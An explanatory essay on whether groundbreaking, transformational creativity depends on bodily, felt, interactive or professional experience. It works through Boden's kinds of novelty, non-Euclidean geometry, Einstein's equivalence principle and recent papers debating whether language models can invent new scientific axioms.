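# Does groundbreaking creativity require experience, and what would that mean for automating AI research?

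## What is transformational novelty, and what counts as experience?

A transformationally novel idea changes the rules or basic concepts of a field, so that people can think thoughts the old rules excluded. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) can produce such ideas. Sceptics hold that AI systems can only recombine and extend ideas people already have, because they lack a body, feelings, or any history of acting in the world and observing the results. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) defend a version of this view in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, arguing that current systems can carry out the steps from established premises to a new theorem but cannot formulate original premises "from sensed experience". The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose vocabulary nearly everyone in the dispute uses, was more open to the possibility. She regarded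 creativity as an ordinary, explicable part of intelligence, and counted a few programs that rewrite their own rules as early, if arguable, examples of transformational creativity in machines.

The answer matters for research automation, meaning AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI researchers. If progress in AI depends on field-changing ideas, and those ideas depend on a kind of experience that machines lack, then automation stalls at some point, however good machines become at everything else. But "experience" has at least four meanings in this dispute and "depends" has three, so the argument has at least a dozen versions, some much better than others.

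### Three kinds of novelty

Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, calls an idea creative when it is new, surprising and valuable, and sorts creative ideas into three kinds by how they come about. Combinational novelty combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Boden defines the other two kinds in terms of a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking that people pick up from their culture or profession, such as a theory in chemistry or a school of painting. The rules of a space allow many thoughts, only some of which people have had. Noughts-and-crosses is such a small space that players made every possible move long ago, while chess has a finite but astronomically large number of possible moves.

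Exploratory novelty is a new idea that the rules of the space already permitted, while transformational novelty changes the space itself. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) describes this change as altering or dropping one or more of the dimensions that define the space. Her example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring when organic molecules were assumed to be strings of carbon atoms. Chemists then spent many years exploring the aromatic compounds that this made thinkable. Boden adds that exploration is the vast majority of what even historically creative scientists do.

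Geometry has examples of all three. Euclid built his system on five postulates, the fifth of which amounts to saying that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point off that line. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes matched points with numbers, so that geometers could solve problems about figures by solving equations. This was combinational because it made a new link between two familiar things, numbers and figures, though one could argue that the method eventually changed the rules of geometry as well.

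Girolamo Saccheri, who died in 1733, did the exploring. He tried to prove the fifth postulate by assuming it false and finding a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry*, he inferred a long series of propositions from the denial until he reached one that he pronounced "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". That proposition conflicted with his Euclidean idea of straight lines rather than with his premises, so the proof assumed what it set out to show. Still, every step before that followed the existing rules of geometry.

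The transformation came in the 1820s, when Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai independently stopped trying to prove the parallel postulate. Lobachevsky built a geometry that assumes the postulate is false. Bolyai developed one that leaves it out, so that a geometer can add either the postulate or its negation. In Lobachevsky's geometry the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, no rectangles exist, and no triangle can exceed a certain area. Saccheri had already found many of these theorems, so the change was mostly in how people interpreted them. Saccheri saw them as steps towards an absurdity, while Lobachevsky saw them as descriptions of another possible space. Someone comparing only the derivations could easily have missed this difference, and anyone who grades the novelty of a machine's output by reading it could make the same mistake.

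Bolyai and Lobachevsky also illustrate Boden's other distinction, between what is new to its maker and what is new in history. Carl Friedrich Gauss had been working in the same direction since the 1790s but had kept quiet for fear of scandal, so Bolyai was not the first to think along these lines, though the geometry was entirely new to him. Boden cares mostly about novelty to the maker, because a theory of the mind has to explain it, while researchers in a field care about novelty in history. The two are closer for AI systems. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) points out that a text missing from a model's training data may well be new in history too, since developers train on nearly everything available. In practice, it is hard to make sure that the idea was missing from the data.

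### When an idea counts as transformational

A well-known weakness of Boden's scheme is that it is hard to test. In 2006 the computer scientist Graeme Ritchie asked what observation could refute the claim that the highest creativity comes from transforming a conceptual space. He set out what such a space would have to provide, examined several candidate formal models, and concluded that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were both still too vague to support testable claims. Dartnall (2005) had made a related point in *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*. Boden models a conceptual space on a grammar, which builds sentences from a stock of elements by fixed rules, but a sculptor who chisels a figure out of marble has no stock of elements to assemble.

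Boden concedes part of this. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that the old rules did not, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, makes the problem more precise by separating the rules that define what belongs to a space from the methods that a particular person uses to search it. Changing the rules may add only one idea to the space, while an idea already in the space may be so hard to reach that finding it matters more than many transformations. A person who changes only their own search method may suddenly reach ideas that others reached long ago. Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, call this last kind of change transformational and say it happens all the time. Their examples include telling a trainee to hold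 a golf club as if it were a bird. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't help us decide whether a field has changed.

Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, offer a more formal definition for science. They draw a field as a graph in which each point is an assumption or rule, and an arrow runs from each rule to whatever it relies on. Axioms rely on nothing further. The transformative potential of a point $v$ is the number of other points that rely on it, directly or through intermediaries:

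$$T(v) = |\mathrm{depends}(v)|$$

They then prove that the point with the greatest potential is always an axiom. Any rule $r$ that is not an axiom relies on some other point $u$, and everything that relies on $r$ also relies on $u$. Since $u$'s score counts $r$ as well, $T(u) \geq T(r) + 1$, so $r$ cannot have the highest score. In geometry, for example, the rule that a triangle's angles sum to 180 degrees depends on the parallel postulate and changes if the postulate does.

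The theorem is almost true by definition, and somebody has to draw the graph before anyone can count. Schapiro and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may best suit formal subjects such as mathematics and computer science. Still, the approach gives a reason to ask, when a new idea changes an assumption, how much of the field rests on that assumption. People can often answer that without first settling what a conceptual space is.

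A workable test is to call a result transformational if it introduces new basic concepts or drops an assumption that the field had treated as fixed, and if others then build on it. The test includes new concepts because of cases like projective geometry, which added to every line an "ideal point" where it meets its parallels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that as a much deeper revolution than the denial of Euclid's parallel postulate. Requiring that others build on the result excludes trivial rule changes.

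It also makes the test slow. Lobachevsky's geometry attracted little attention for about forty years, until the late 1860s, and would probably have remained a curiosity if mathematicians had not found a place for it within projective and differential geometry. A result that is a few months old can therefore pass the first part of the test before we know whether it passes the second. Neglect also doesn't prove that an idea was poor. Doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying, correctly, that they could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands.

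The test assesses only results, but many arguments about AI and creativity concern the mental process behind them. Nanay's *An experiential account of creativity* distinguishes the creativity of a mental process from the originality of its product and argues that neither implies the other. A pupil who finds a clever way to solve a school maths problem thinks creatively, even though the whole class gets the same answer. Conversely, Charles Goodyear reportedly dropped one substance after another into liquid rubber, including cream cheese, until sulphur vulcanized it. If he just tried each substance in turn, the process was mechanical, but the discovery was still original.

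Nanay then defines creative thinking by the thinker's experience. The thinker must experience the idea as something they had not thought possible before, and must be right about that. By this definition, a machine without consciousness cannot think creatively, whatever it produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) describes other philosophers who require that an agent make the thing, which rules out a unique and beautiful snowflake. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, also argue that the process must meet a condition for something to count as creative. These may all be correct accounts of the word, but they have no bearing on forecasts without the further premise that a process that fails these requirements cannot produce groundbreaking results. Boden noted that many people would deny "real" creativity to a computer even if its theories were as groundbreaking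 as Einstein's, but that denial would matter little to a company using the computer for research.

### Four meanings of "experience"

Bodily experience is sensing and acting on the physical world through a body. People who cite Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator usually have this kind in mind. A robot vacuum cleaner has a little bodily experience, but presumably no feelings. Felt experience is consciousness, which means there is something it is like to be the system. A newborn baby very probably has felt experience, even though it has no training in any profession. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether any machine has felt experience.

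Interactive experience means trying actions, observing the results and learning from them, either in the physical world or inside a computer. A program can gain it without a body, for example by playing millions of games of a board game against itself. A person who has read many books on sailing but never sailed has no interactive experience of sailing, despite having a body. This sense of experience matters most in the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton's account of discovery. Professional experience, finally, is the know-how and judgment that people build up over years in a field, much of which nobody writes down. A veteran mathematician has it without ever having run a laboratory experiment, but even a brilliant first-year student does not have it yet.

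Boden describes a case that involved some kinds of experience but not others. Some theorists had argued that a program can improve a sensor but never originate one, because a first light-sensitive organ can arise only through physical contact between a living body and light. Researchers at the University of Sussex were using an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best performers, to develop oscillator circuits in real hardware. They ended up with a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended on accidents such as the order in which someone had set the switches and the presence of a plugged-in soldering iron. The process involved physical contact with the world, and trial and selection, but no professional experience, and hardly anyone would credit it with feelings. The case also suggests that the theorists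 were partly right, since the same algorithm running in a pure simulation could not have found a signal that nobody had put there.

Arguments about creativity tend to shift between different senses of "experience". In Franceschelli and Musolesi's claim about original premises, "sensed experience" could mean that a system needs cameras and limbs or that it needs to feel something. Engineers can attach a language model to a robot, but they don't know how to give it feelings or how to check whether they had succeeded.

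### Three readings of "requires"

The claim that inventing a new geometry requires bodily experience could mean three things. It could mean that the thinker needs the experience while having the idea, which seems too strong, since a geometer can work lying still in a dark room. It could mean that the thinker needed it while learning, because only a creature that grew up moving among solid objects could acquire the concepts of line and plane that Lobachevsky went on to alter. This is more plausible but very hard to test on people, because every human geometer has had a body all along. Or it could mean that somebody in the community once needed it and passed on the results. The mathematician Henri Poincaré held something like this about the geometry that physicists use, arguing that they choose it partly because experience has acquainted them with solid bodies and how they move.

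How much of an obstacle each reading poses for AI depends on the system. If the thinker needs bodily experience now, a system that only reads and writes text can't qualify, at least until someone gives it a robot to work through. If the thinker needed it while learning, the obstacle is the training, which developers could change by adding robots or perhaps good simulations. If it is enough that somebody once had the experience, a system trained on human writing inherits much of it second-hand. The obstacle then remains only for ideas that require an observation nobody has yet made or know-how nobody has written down. The same three readings apply to feelings, interaction and professional judgment, and a person can consistently accept one reading for one sense of experience and reject all the others.

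### How language models are made

Which kinds of experience a language model has depends on how its developers build and use it. The model is a large neural network that works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

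In the first stage, imitation training, developers feed the model a huge amount of text, mostly human writing, and adjust its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The program writes by drawing a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. At this stage the model has learned from records of other people's experience and has not tried anything itself.

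Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces answers, a person or an automatic procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may reflect people's preferences or whether an answer is correct. Correctness can often be established without human help by a checker, a procedure that tells good candidates from bad, such as a program that verifies proofs. This is interactive experience in the ordinary sense, though often within a narrow set of tasks. It complicates the sceptical argument, much of which rests on the first stage of training. In 2023 Franceschelli and Musolesi judged transformational creativity out of reach of the training methods then in use, but granted that other forms of training might in theory overcome this limit. In 2026 they still expected a model to stay within what it learned from human text, unless later training had pushed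 it away from that.

Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. At each step the model receives the user's request, the latest observation and a summary of what has happened so far. It writes out some reasoning and an action, usually code, and a surrounding program runs the code and feeds back the result. The tools can include search engines, other programs and even physical robots, so an agent can act and observe the results, as a researcher does. But the model's internal numbers normally stay fixed after training, so when an agent's experiment fails, it keeps the lesson only as text, in its notes or in the record of the task, unless developers later train a model on that text.

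## Does inventing new scientific principles require a body?

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a much-discussed argument that inventing new scientific principles requires a body. It claims that a large language model (LLM) with the knowledge available to Albert Einstein could not have invented general relativity, his theory of gravity. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, where he helped build AlphaProof, a system that proves olympiad-level theorems, so he doesn't have a low opinion of machine reasoning. He later presented the essay as a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Franceschelli and Musolesi draw on it for their claim about original premises.

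Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. It shows discovery as a cycle in which an intuitive jump leads from sense experience to axioms, and deduction leads from the axioms to statements that people can check against experience. Zahavy thinks machines are quickly mastering deduction but can't make the jump.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

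The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce sorted inferences into three types. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a wet lawn. In deduction, someone who knows that rain wets lawns and that it rained last night concludes that the lawn is wet. In induction, someone who has seen many wet lawns after rainy nights concludes that rain wets lawns. In abduction, someone comes home to a wet lawn and guesses that it rained. Rain would explain the wet lawn, but the guess may be wrong, since a neighbour could have run a sprinkler.

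The owner of the lawn already knows about rain, whereas Einstein needed an explanation that nobody had thought of. Zahavy's definition of abduction covers both cases, because it includes inferring either a particular cause or a new rule. Language models are fairly good at the easier kind, which is inferring a familiar cause. Floridi and colleagues report that models often pick the best explanation for a short story at a near-human level, but argue that text-only models merely imitate the explanations in human writing. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can match symptoms to a known disease, as a doctor does, but says they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

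### Einstein's elevator

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity applies to observers moving at constant velocity. In 1907, while writing a review of the theory, he tried to extend it to accelerating observers and had what he later called the happiest thought of his life. He realized that someone falling freely from the roof of a house finds no gravitational field nearby. Anything the person drops on the way down falls alongside and seems to float.

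The better-known version puts a physicist in a sealed elevator. If the elevator is standing on the Earth, the floor presses against the physicist's feet, and an apple and a hammer dropped together hit the floor together. Now imagine the elevator in deep space, with something pulling it upwards so that it gains speed at the rate at which things fall on the Earth. The floor still presses against the physicist's feet. When the physicist lets go of the apple and the hammer, nothing pulls on them any more, so the floor reaches both at the same moment. The physicist can't tell from inside which situation this is. Conversely, if the elevator is on the Earth and its cable is cut, everything inside floats as it would in a box drifting through empty space.

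Einstein concluded that a uniform gravitational field and a uniform acceleration are physically equivalent. This equivalence principle holds only within a small region of a real gravitational field, since objects that fall side by side over a long distance drift together as they fall toward the Earth's centre. If a beam of light crosses an elevator accelerating upward, the floor gains on the beam, so the light hits the far wall slightly lower than it started. By the equivalence principle, gravity must bend light too. Einstein also inferred that clocks run slower where gravity is stronger.

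It took him until November 1915 to find equations that fitted the principle. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had considered very nearly the right mathematical object and rejected it, because they wrongly thought that it failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Zahavy regards those two years as a mechanical search that a modern AI system could plausibly carry out. His argument is about the step in 1907, and runs roughly as follows:

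1. Newton's theory of gravity fitted the data almost perfectly. Its one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers put down to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Induction therefore had almost nothing to work on.
2. Axioms are the starting points of deduction, so Einstein can't have deduced them.
3. He must therefore have reached them by abduction.
4. He did this by simulating bodily sensation: the acceleration he imagined felt the same as the gravity he remembered, so he inferred that they were the same thing.
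5. Language models have no bodily sensations to remember or imagine.
6. Language models therefore can't make this kind of jump.

The conclusion also requires that there be no other way to reach the same axioms. Zahavy supports this mostly by ruling out induction and deduction, but that doesn't rule out abduction without a body.

### What physicists had already written down

The fact that Einstein reinterpreted was in the textbooks, and a short derivation shows why it looked like a coincidence. Newton's physics uses mass in two ways. Inertial mass $m_i$ says how hard a body is to accelerate, and gravitational mass $m_g$ says how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body obeys both $F = m_i a$ and $F = m_g g$, where $g$ is the strength of the gravitational field, so its acceleration is

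$$a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\, g$$

Newton's laws don't require the ratio $m_g/m_i$ to be the same for lead and wood. In electricity, the corresponding ratio of charge to inertial mass differs between kinds of particles, so an electric field accelerates them differently. But for gravity, every experiment gave the same ratio. Zahavy notes that Newton confirmed this with pendulums to one part in a thousand and that Loránd Eötvös later reached one part in a billion. With suitable units the ratio is 1, so $a = g$ for everything that falls.

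If the floor of an elevator in deep space accelerates upwards at a rate $a_0$, every object that the physicist lets go of accelerates towards the floor at $a_0$, whatever it is made of. Gravity therefore has the same odd property as the apparent force in an accelerating vehicle. Anyone can see this by comparing two formulas, without imagining any pressure on the soles of their feet. Newton had published the mechanics of the falling elevator in 1687. A corollary in his *Principia* shows that if bodies all undergo the same acceleration in the same direction, they move relative to each other as if nothing were acting on them.

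When Einstein first published the equivalence principle, in 1907, he compared two coordinate systems, one accelerating and one at rest in a uniform gravitational field, without mentioning a physicist or an elevator. He justified treating the two systems alike on the grounds that all bodies fall equally fast. He went beyond Newton by assuming that the equivalence holds for all of physics, including light and clocks.

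So a machine would have had something to notice, even though Newton's predictions were almost perfect. A coincidence that holds to one part in a billion needs an explanation. Newton's theory also contradicted special relativity, because its gravity acts instantly across any distance and special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy concedes that a conceptual clash of this sort started Einstein's search, and that an AI system built to look for inconsistencies in the scientific literature might well find it. He replies that finding an error is different from finding the fix. That is true, but it is a different argument. A lack of faulty predictions would stop a system that learns only by reducing its errors on measurements, but not necessarily one that has read what physicists wrote about the foundations of their subject.

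Zahavy also considers the objection that Einstein was compressing after all, since he replaced two concepts, inertia and gravity, with one. He answers that the simplicity appeared only in hindsight. Einstein went through abandoned tensors and wrong equations to get there, and a system optimizing for a shorter description would instead have added the hypothetical planet Vulcan. That seems right for a system that takes only steps that shorten the description immediately, but it is less clear for one that can pursue an awkward idea for a while and judge it later.

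Nobody can deduce axioms, but this matters less than it seems to, because a statement can be an axiom in one version of a theory and a theorem in another. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports an objection to Zahavy by the blogger Yong Zheng-Xin, who points to Richard Feynman's later reconstruction of general relativity. Feynman assumed special relativity and quantum field theory, supposed that a massless particle with two units of spin carries gravity, and derived Einstein's field equations largely by deduction. In this version, universal free fall is a result rather than an assumption. The reconstruction shows that general relativity can be reached without Einstein's elevator thought experiment. It doesn't show that a machine could have found the theory in 1907, because Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for and used quantum theory, which other people had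 first needed to invent.

Zahavy makes another concession that may weaken his argument more than he acknowledges. He says that current systems could in theory find and remove mistaken assumptions by systematically going through subsets of a theory's axioms. Some scientific breakthroughs consist entirely of removing an assumption. Bolyai got a new geometry by leaving out the parallel postulate, and a program that dropped each of Euclid's postulates in turn would have produced the same remaining axioms. The program would still have had to identify the result as worth developing.

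### What the bodily image added

Einstein's description of his thinking gives Zahavy's account some support. Zahavy quotes him as saying that words seemed to play no role in it. In the same letter, to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, Einstein described the elements of his thought as signs and images, "of visual and some of muscular type". The muscular elements are fairly direct evidence that his thinking involved bodily imagery.

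His account of the happiest thought, written in about 1920, is more mixed. Zahavy's quotation leaves out a sentence in which Einstein compares the gravitational field to the electric field that a moving magnet produces. An observer moving with the magnet finds no such field, just as the person falling from the roof finds no gravitational field. Einstein had opened his 1905 paper on special relativity with the magnet example. So he described the happiest thought partly as an analogy between two areas of physics, and even Franceschelli and Musolesi think language models can produce new combinations of familiar ideas. Such testimony is also weak evidence in either direction. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) cites psychological research in which people confidently misidentified the causes of their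 own behaviour.

John Norton, the historian and philosopher of science whose chronology Zahavy follows, has a general view of thought experiments that fits badly with a bodily account. He holds that they are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. Whatever a thought experiment justifies, someone could justify equally well by writing out the premises, and details such as the elevator contribute nothing to the conclusion. For the equivalence principle, the premises would be that all bodies fall alike, that no mechanical experiment can therefore distinguish gravity from acceleration, and that what holds for mechanical experiments holds for all others. The last premise is the bold one, and no sensation could support it. In an elevator three metres wide that accelerates at $g$, a beam of light drops by

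$$\frac{1}{2}\, g \left(\frac{3\ \text{m}}{c}\right)^2 \approx 5 \times 10^{-16}\ \text{m}$$

during its crossing, which is less than the width of a proton.

Other philosophers, such as Nancy Nersessian, disagree with Norton. She thinks scientists arrive at new concepts by building and running models in their minds. Norton's point is also mostly about what justifies a conclusion, whereas the question here is how someone comes to think of it. Even if the finished argument doesn't mention the falling man, imagining him may have drawn Einstein's attention to the right coincidence out of the many that physicists had recorded. This seems the most plausible account of what the image did. If it is right, a machine would need some other way to decide which known facts to take seriously, and nobody has shown that this would require a body.

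Every physicist since Galileo had a body and knew that things fall at the same rate, but none of them drew Einstein's conclusion before 1907. A body could still be necessary, as oxygen was, but it can't explain why Einstein had the idea in 1907. Special relativity can explain much more, since physicists had far less reason to rethink gravity without it.

Zahavy calls Einstein's reasoning manipulative abduction, a term he takes from the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani. It means forming hypotheses by working with a model and watching what happens. Magnani's idea is broader than simulated sensation and includes work with diagrams and other external aids, such as those used in the discovery of non-Euclidean geometry, one of his examples. A program can draw and alter a diagram without a body, so manipulative abduction in this broad sense doesn't obviously exclude machines.

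### Ideas that nobody could have felt

One famous case isn't enough to show that scientific revolutions generally depend on bodily imagery, and several others seem not to have depended on it. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg stopped trying to picture how electrons orbit inside atoms, since nobody could observe the orbits. He worked instead with tables of quantities tied to the measurable frequency and brightness of the light that atoms give off. When he multiplied two such tables, the result depended on their order, which troubled him until Max Born recognised the operation as matrix multiplication. In the resulting theory, matrix mechanics, position times momentum differs from momentum times position, which corresponds to nothing anyone has felt.

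Erwin Schrödinger said that Heisenberg's method repelled him because it could not be visualised. In 1926 he published a theory of waves that physicists found much easier to picture, and then argued that the two theories were mathematically equivalent. Physicists had reached essentially the same theory with pictures and without them. A defender of Zahavy could fairly answer that Heisenberg had plenty of data that the old theory failed to explain, and that he began from the classical equations for things that swing and vibrate. But the premise that the order of multiplication matters was new to physics, and Heisenberg reached it by giving up the mental picture.

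Balani and Panda propose Max Planck as another case. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed portions, $E = h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ a new constant. Balani and Panda say he did this because classical physics predicted that a hot body would emit infinite energy. Historians generally think that prediction played little or no role in his thinking, and that he had found a formula that fitted new measurements and was looking for a way to derive it. That makes the case look more like induction than Balani and Panda allow, but neither account includes a bodily thought experiment.

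In geometry, the bodily sense of space was probably a hindrance, since Saccheri's idea of a straight line kept him from accepting his own results. Gangloff accepts that non-Euclidean geometry was a jump of the kind Zahavy describes, because centuries of failed proofs needed an explanation and the explanation was a new kind of object. But he doubts that the ability to make such jumps is a single capacity. Alan Turing, for example, invented his theoretical computing machine by defining mathematically what a clerk does when following a rulebook. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai took entropy from physics and used it to classify abstract dynamical systems. If mathematicians get new concepts in such different ways, the lack of a body might block only some of those ways.

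Zahavy's other examples support the same conclusion. He cites Johannes Kepler's Neoplatonic belief in the centrality of the Sun and the anger behind Karl Marx's analysis of capital. From these he concludes that an inventive system may need strong beliefs about how the world should be structured. Marx's anger may raise the question of whether invention requires feelings, but Kepler's belief was a philosophical doctrine that he could have learned from books.

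The strongest argument for needing a body is that mathematicians draw on physical experience they had before they began doing mathematics. The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people understand even abstract mathematics through metaphors drawn from bodily activity. They trace arithmetic to collecting objects, building things out of parts, measuring with a stick and walking along a path. Addition is understood as putting two piles together, and negative numbers as steps in the other direction from the starting point. They say people understand infinity by imagining that an endless process has a final result. If they are right, even Lobachevsky's geometry and Heisenberg's tables ultimately derive from bodily activity.

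Mathematicians who reviewed the book often liked it as an account of how people learn, but many rejected its philosophy. They objected that a metaphor is different from a definition. One mathematician may picture a function as a curve and another as a machine that turns inputs into outputs, and they will still agree about every theorem. Much of the evidence also comes from how people talk about mathematics and how textbooks present it, which is better evidence about teaching than about invention. Even if Lakoff and Núñez are right about the origin of human concepts, a language model learns from text by people who thought with those metaphors, and may pick up the structure of the concepts without any bodily experience. We can't tell from their theory whether something is lost when concepts are learned this way.

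### Using a library that bodies built

The most developed reply to Zahavy builds on this possibility. In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) rejects one specific thesis, that a reasoner must be in continuous bodily contact with the world to perform scientific abduction. He accepts that bodies are one good route to new ideas, and that people with bodies created the diagrams and notations of science.

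Michael Farmer proposes an alternative he calls representational grounding. Changing how a problem is represented can reveal structure that was hard to see. A graph of a system's possible states may show a repeating cycle that people would miss in a list of measurements, even though the graph adds no new information. Farmer thinks scientific diagrams are especially useful because each discipline has gradually settled on drawings that match its mathematics. For example, some physical fields look the same after a rotation of 180 degrees. Researchers in several disciplines draw them as short lines with no arrowhead, or with one at each end, because a single arrowhead would suggest a direction that doesn't exist. A system that recognises the drawing can find related mathematics in another discipline even when the two disciplines use different words.

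His evidence is a single session on 10 July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that accepts images as well as text. Farmer showed it a figure summarising a model of gravitational-wave memory, the lasting displacement left by a passing gravitational wave. He told it to search the web for similar-looking images and check their sources for ways to improve the memory model, without naming a field to look in. Claude noted that part of the figure followed a drawing convention from cosmology. It then proposed that the memory model's central mathematics was equivalent to the Kaiser–Squires method, which cosmologists use to map dark matter from slight distortions in the shapes of galaxies.

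The proposal was specific enough to test. One can break any pattern on a sphere into components labelled by a whole number $\ell$, where larger values mean finer detail. According to Farmer, both theories multiply each component by

$$(\ell-1)\,\ell\,(\ell+1)(\ell+2)$$

apart from a constant factor. The expression is zero for $\ell = 0$ and $\ell = 1$, so both theories lose exactly the same two coarsest kinds of pattern. In a numerical check, the dark-matter method also recovered an artificial gravitational-memory source almost perfectly, except for those components.

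Farmer acknowledges several limits of this episode. A person supplied the search strategy. The figure contained labels and equations, so the model may have relied on those more than on the drawing. The session was part of a longer research project with the same model, and he can't rule out that earlier material influenced it. He ran the initial checks within the same workflow that had produced the idea. His literature search didn't find the connection, but he doesn't know whether it is new. He has designed a benchmark with thirty figures, including decoys that look similar but have different mathematics. He had not run it when he published.

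Even if all of this were settled in Farmer's favour, the episode would be a case of combinational novelty, because it links two existing pieces of mathematics, whereas Zahavy's claim is about new axioms. Balani and Panda try to connect the example to Zahavy's claim by suggesting that the equivalence principle may itself be what Farmer calls an identity abduction, a proposal that two things people had described separately are the same. Inertial and gravitational mass fit that description well. But Einstein also extended the identity from falling bodies to all of physics, and Farmer's example has no equivalent step.

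Farmer's argument mostly doesn't address the view that each thinker needs a body while learning. He says he wouldn't object if his opponents meant only that scientific skill derives from communities of people with bodies, since language models already train on what such communities have written. But a model that learned from text and images had no body while it was learning, so a defender of the stronger view could say that the model in the July session lacked something that would have shown up on a harder problem. To test that, researchers would need problems on which having a body during training should make a difference.

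Controlled experiments on machine abduction cover only parts of the jump. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tested fourteen models on filling in incomplete tables. Without further instructions, the mathematically natural completion adds as little as possible. The researchers then added constraints that ruled it out and left one correct structure, containing elements that the tables had not mentioned. In the simplest example, the natural answer for a missing set has one member, while the correct answer has three, two of which trade places under a given operation. On the main tests, three of the models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints, and the correct one in 159 of 162 trials with them. So these models can abandon a default and build something unfamiliar. But the researchers supplied the constraints and the form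 of the answer, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which constraints to impose.

Models did worse when they had to find the new rule themselves. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) secretly altered the rules of formal systems such as the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Models often noticed that something had changed but struggled to identify which rules, especially when several changes interacted. This resembles Zahavy's distinction between finding an error and finding the fix, but it gives little support to his explanation. People don't learn the lambda calculus through physical experience, so whatever the models lacked on this task was probably not a body.

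### Grounding without embodiment

Zahavy's argument builds on an older worry that a system which only manipulates symbols can't know what they mean. He compares language models to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese handles Chinese characters by following rules. Grounding is whatever connects symbols to the things they stand for. Zahavy treats it as a matter of sensation, but there are other accounts of it.

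In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as consistent links between symbols and a reality outside the symbols, which may be digital. They break intelligence down into motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models can write fluent text without it, but that the other three do. A system can't pursue a goal unless something outside the symbols makes some states better than others, and it can't learn what causes what unless it acts and observes the results. They argue that a program can get this grounding by acting within a digital environment with stable rules, and cite programs that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and error.

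This argument is about intelligence in general, so it doesn't show that a system with all four abilities would invent new scientific principles. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that their conclusion also depends heavily on the definitions. They also concede that although physical intuition can in theory come from images and sound, this is so inefficient that a body may be the only practical way to get it, which helps Zahavy's case. They respond that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. That supports their thesis, but Zahavy's example is a discovery about gravity, where he thinks physical intuition mattered.

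The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. All three researchers think learning to predict text isn't enough, and they want systems that act and observe the results. They disagree about whether those systems must act in an environment that resembles the physical world.

### Simulated worlds

Zahavy proposes using a world model, a program that has learned to generate a consistent environment, rather than giving language models an actual body. He distinguishes this from an ordinary video generator, which shows a falling apple because apples in its training videos usually fall. Zahavy wants a system that lets an agent intervene, and names Google DeepMind's Genie as an early example. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, an agent would need to be able to cut the elevator's cable and see what happens inside.

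If that would be enough, then the requirement is interactive experience in something that behaves like the physical world, not felt sensation. Language-model agents can already get a crude form of this experience by writing and running code that simulates a box, an apple and a hammer, and cutting the simulated cable repeatedly. Zahavy could reply that such a simulation contains only the physics that the programmer put in. But a learned world model has a similar problem, because it gets its physics from recordings of the familiar world. Zahavy himself cites evidence that models can fit data well and still miss the laws behind them.

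An agent in a simulated elevator would find that everything inside falls at the same rate, which physicists had known for centuries. It would still have to decide that this was a principle rather than a coincidence, and that it applied to light. Zahavy calls this translation from simulation into axioms the critical bottleneck, and a better simulator doesn't obviously help with it. A better simulator might help more when it shows the agent something nobody has written down. Gangloff suggests how this could happen in mathematics: an agent that repeatedly changes a simulated physical system might notice that some quantity always stays constant or only increases, and carry that quantity over into abstract mathematics, as Kolmogorov and Sinai did with entropy.

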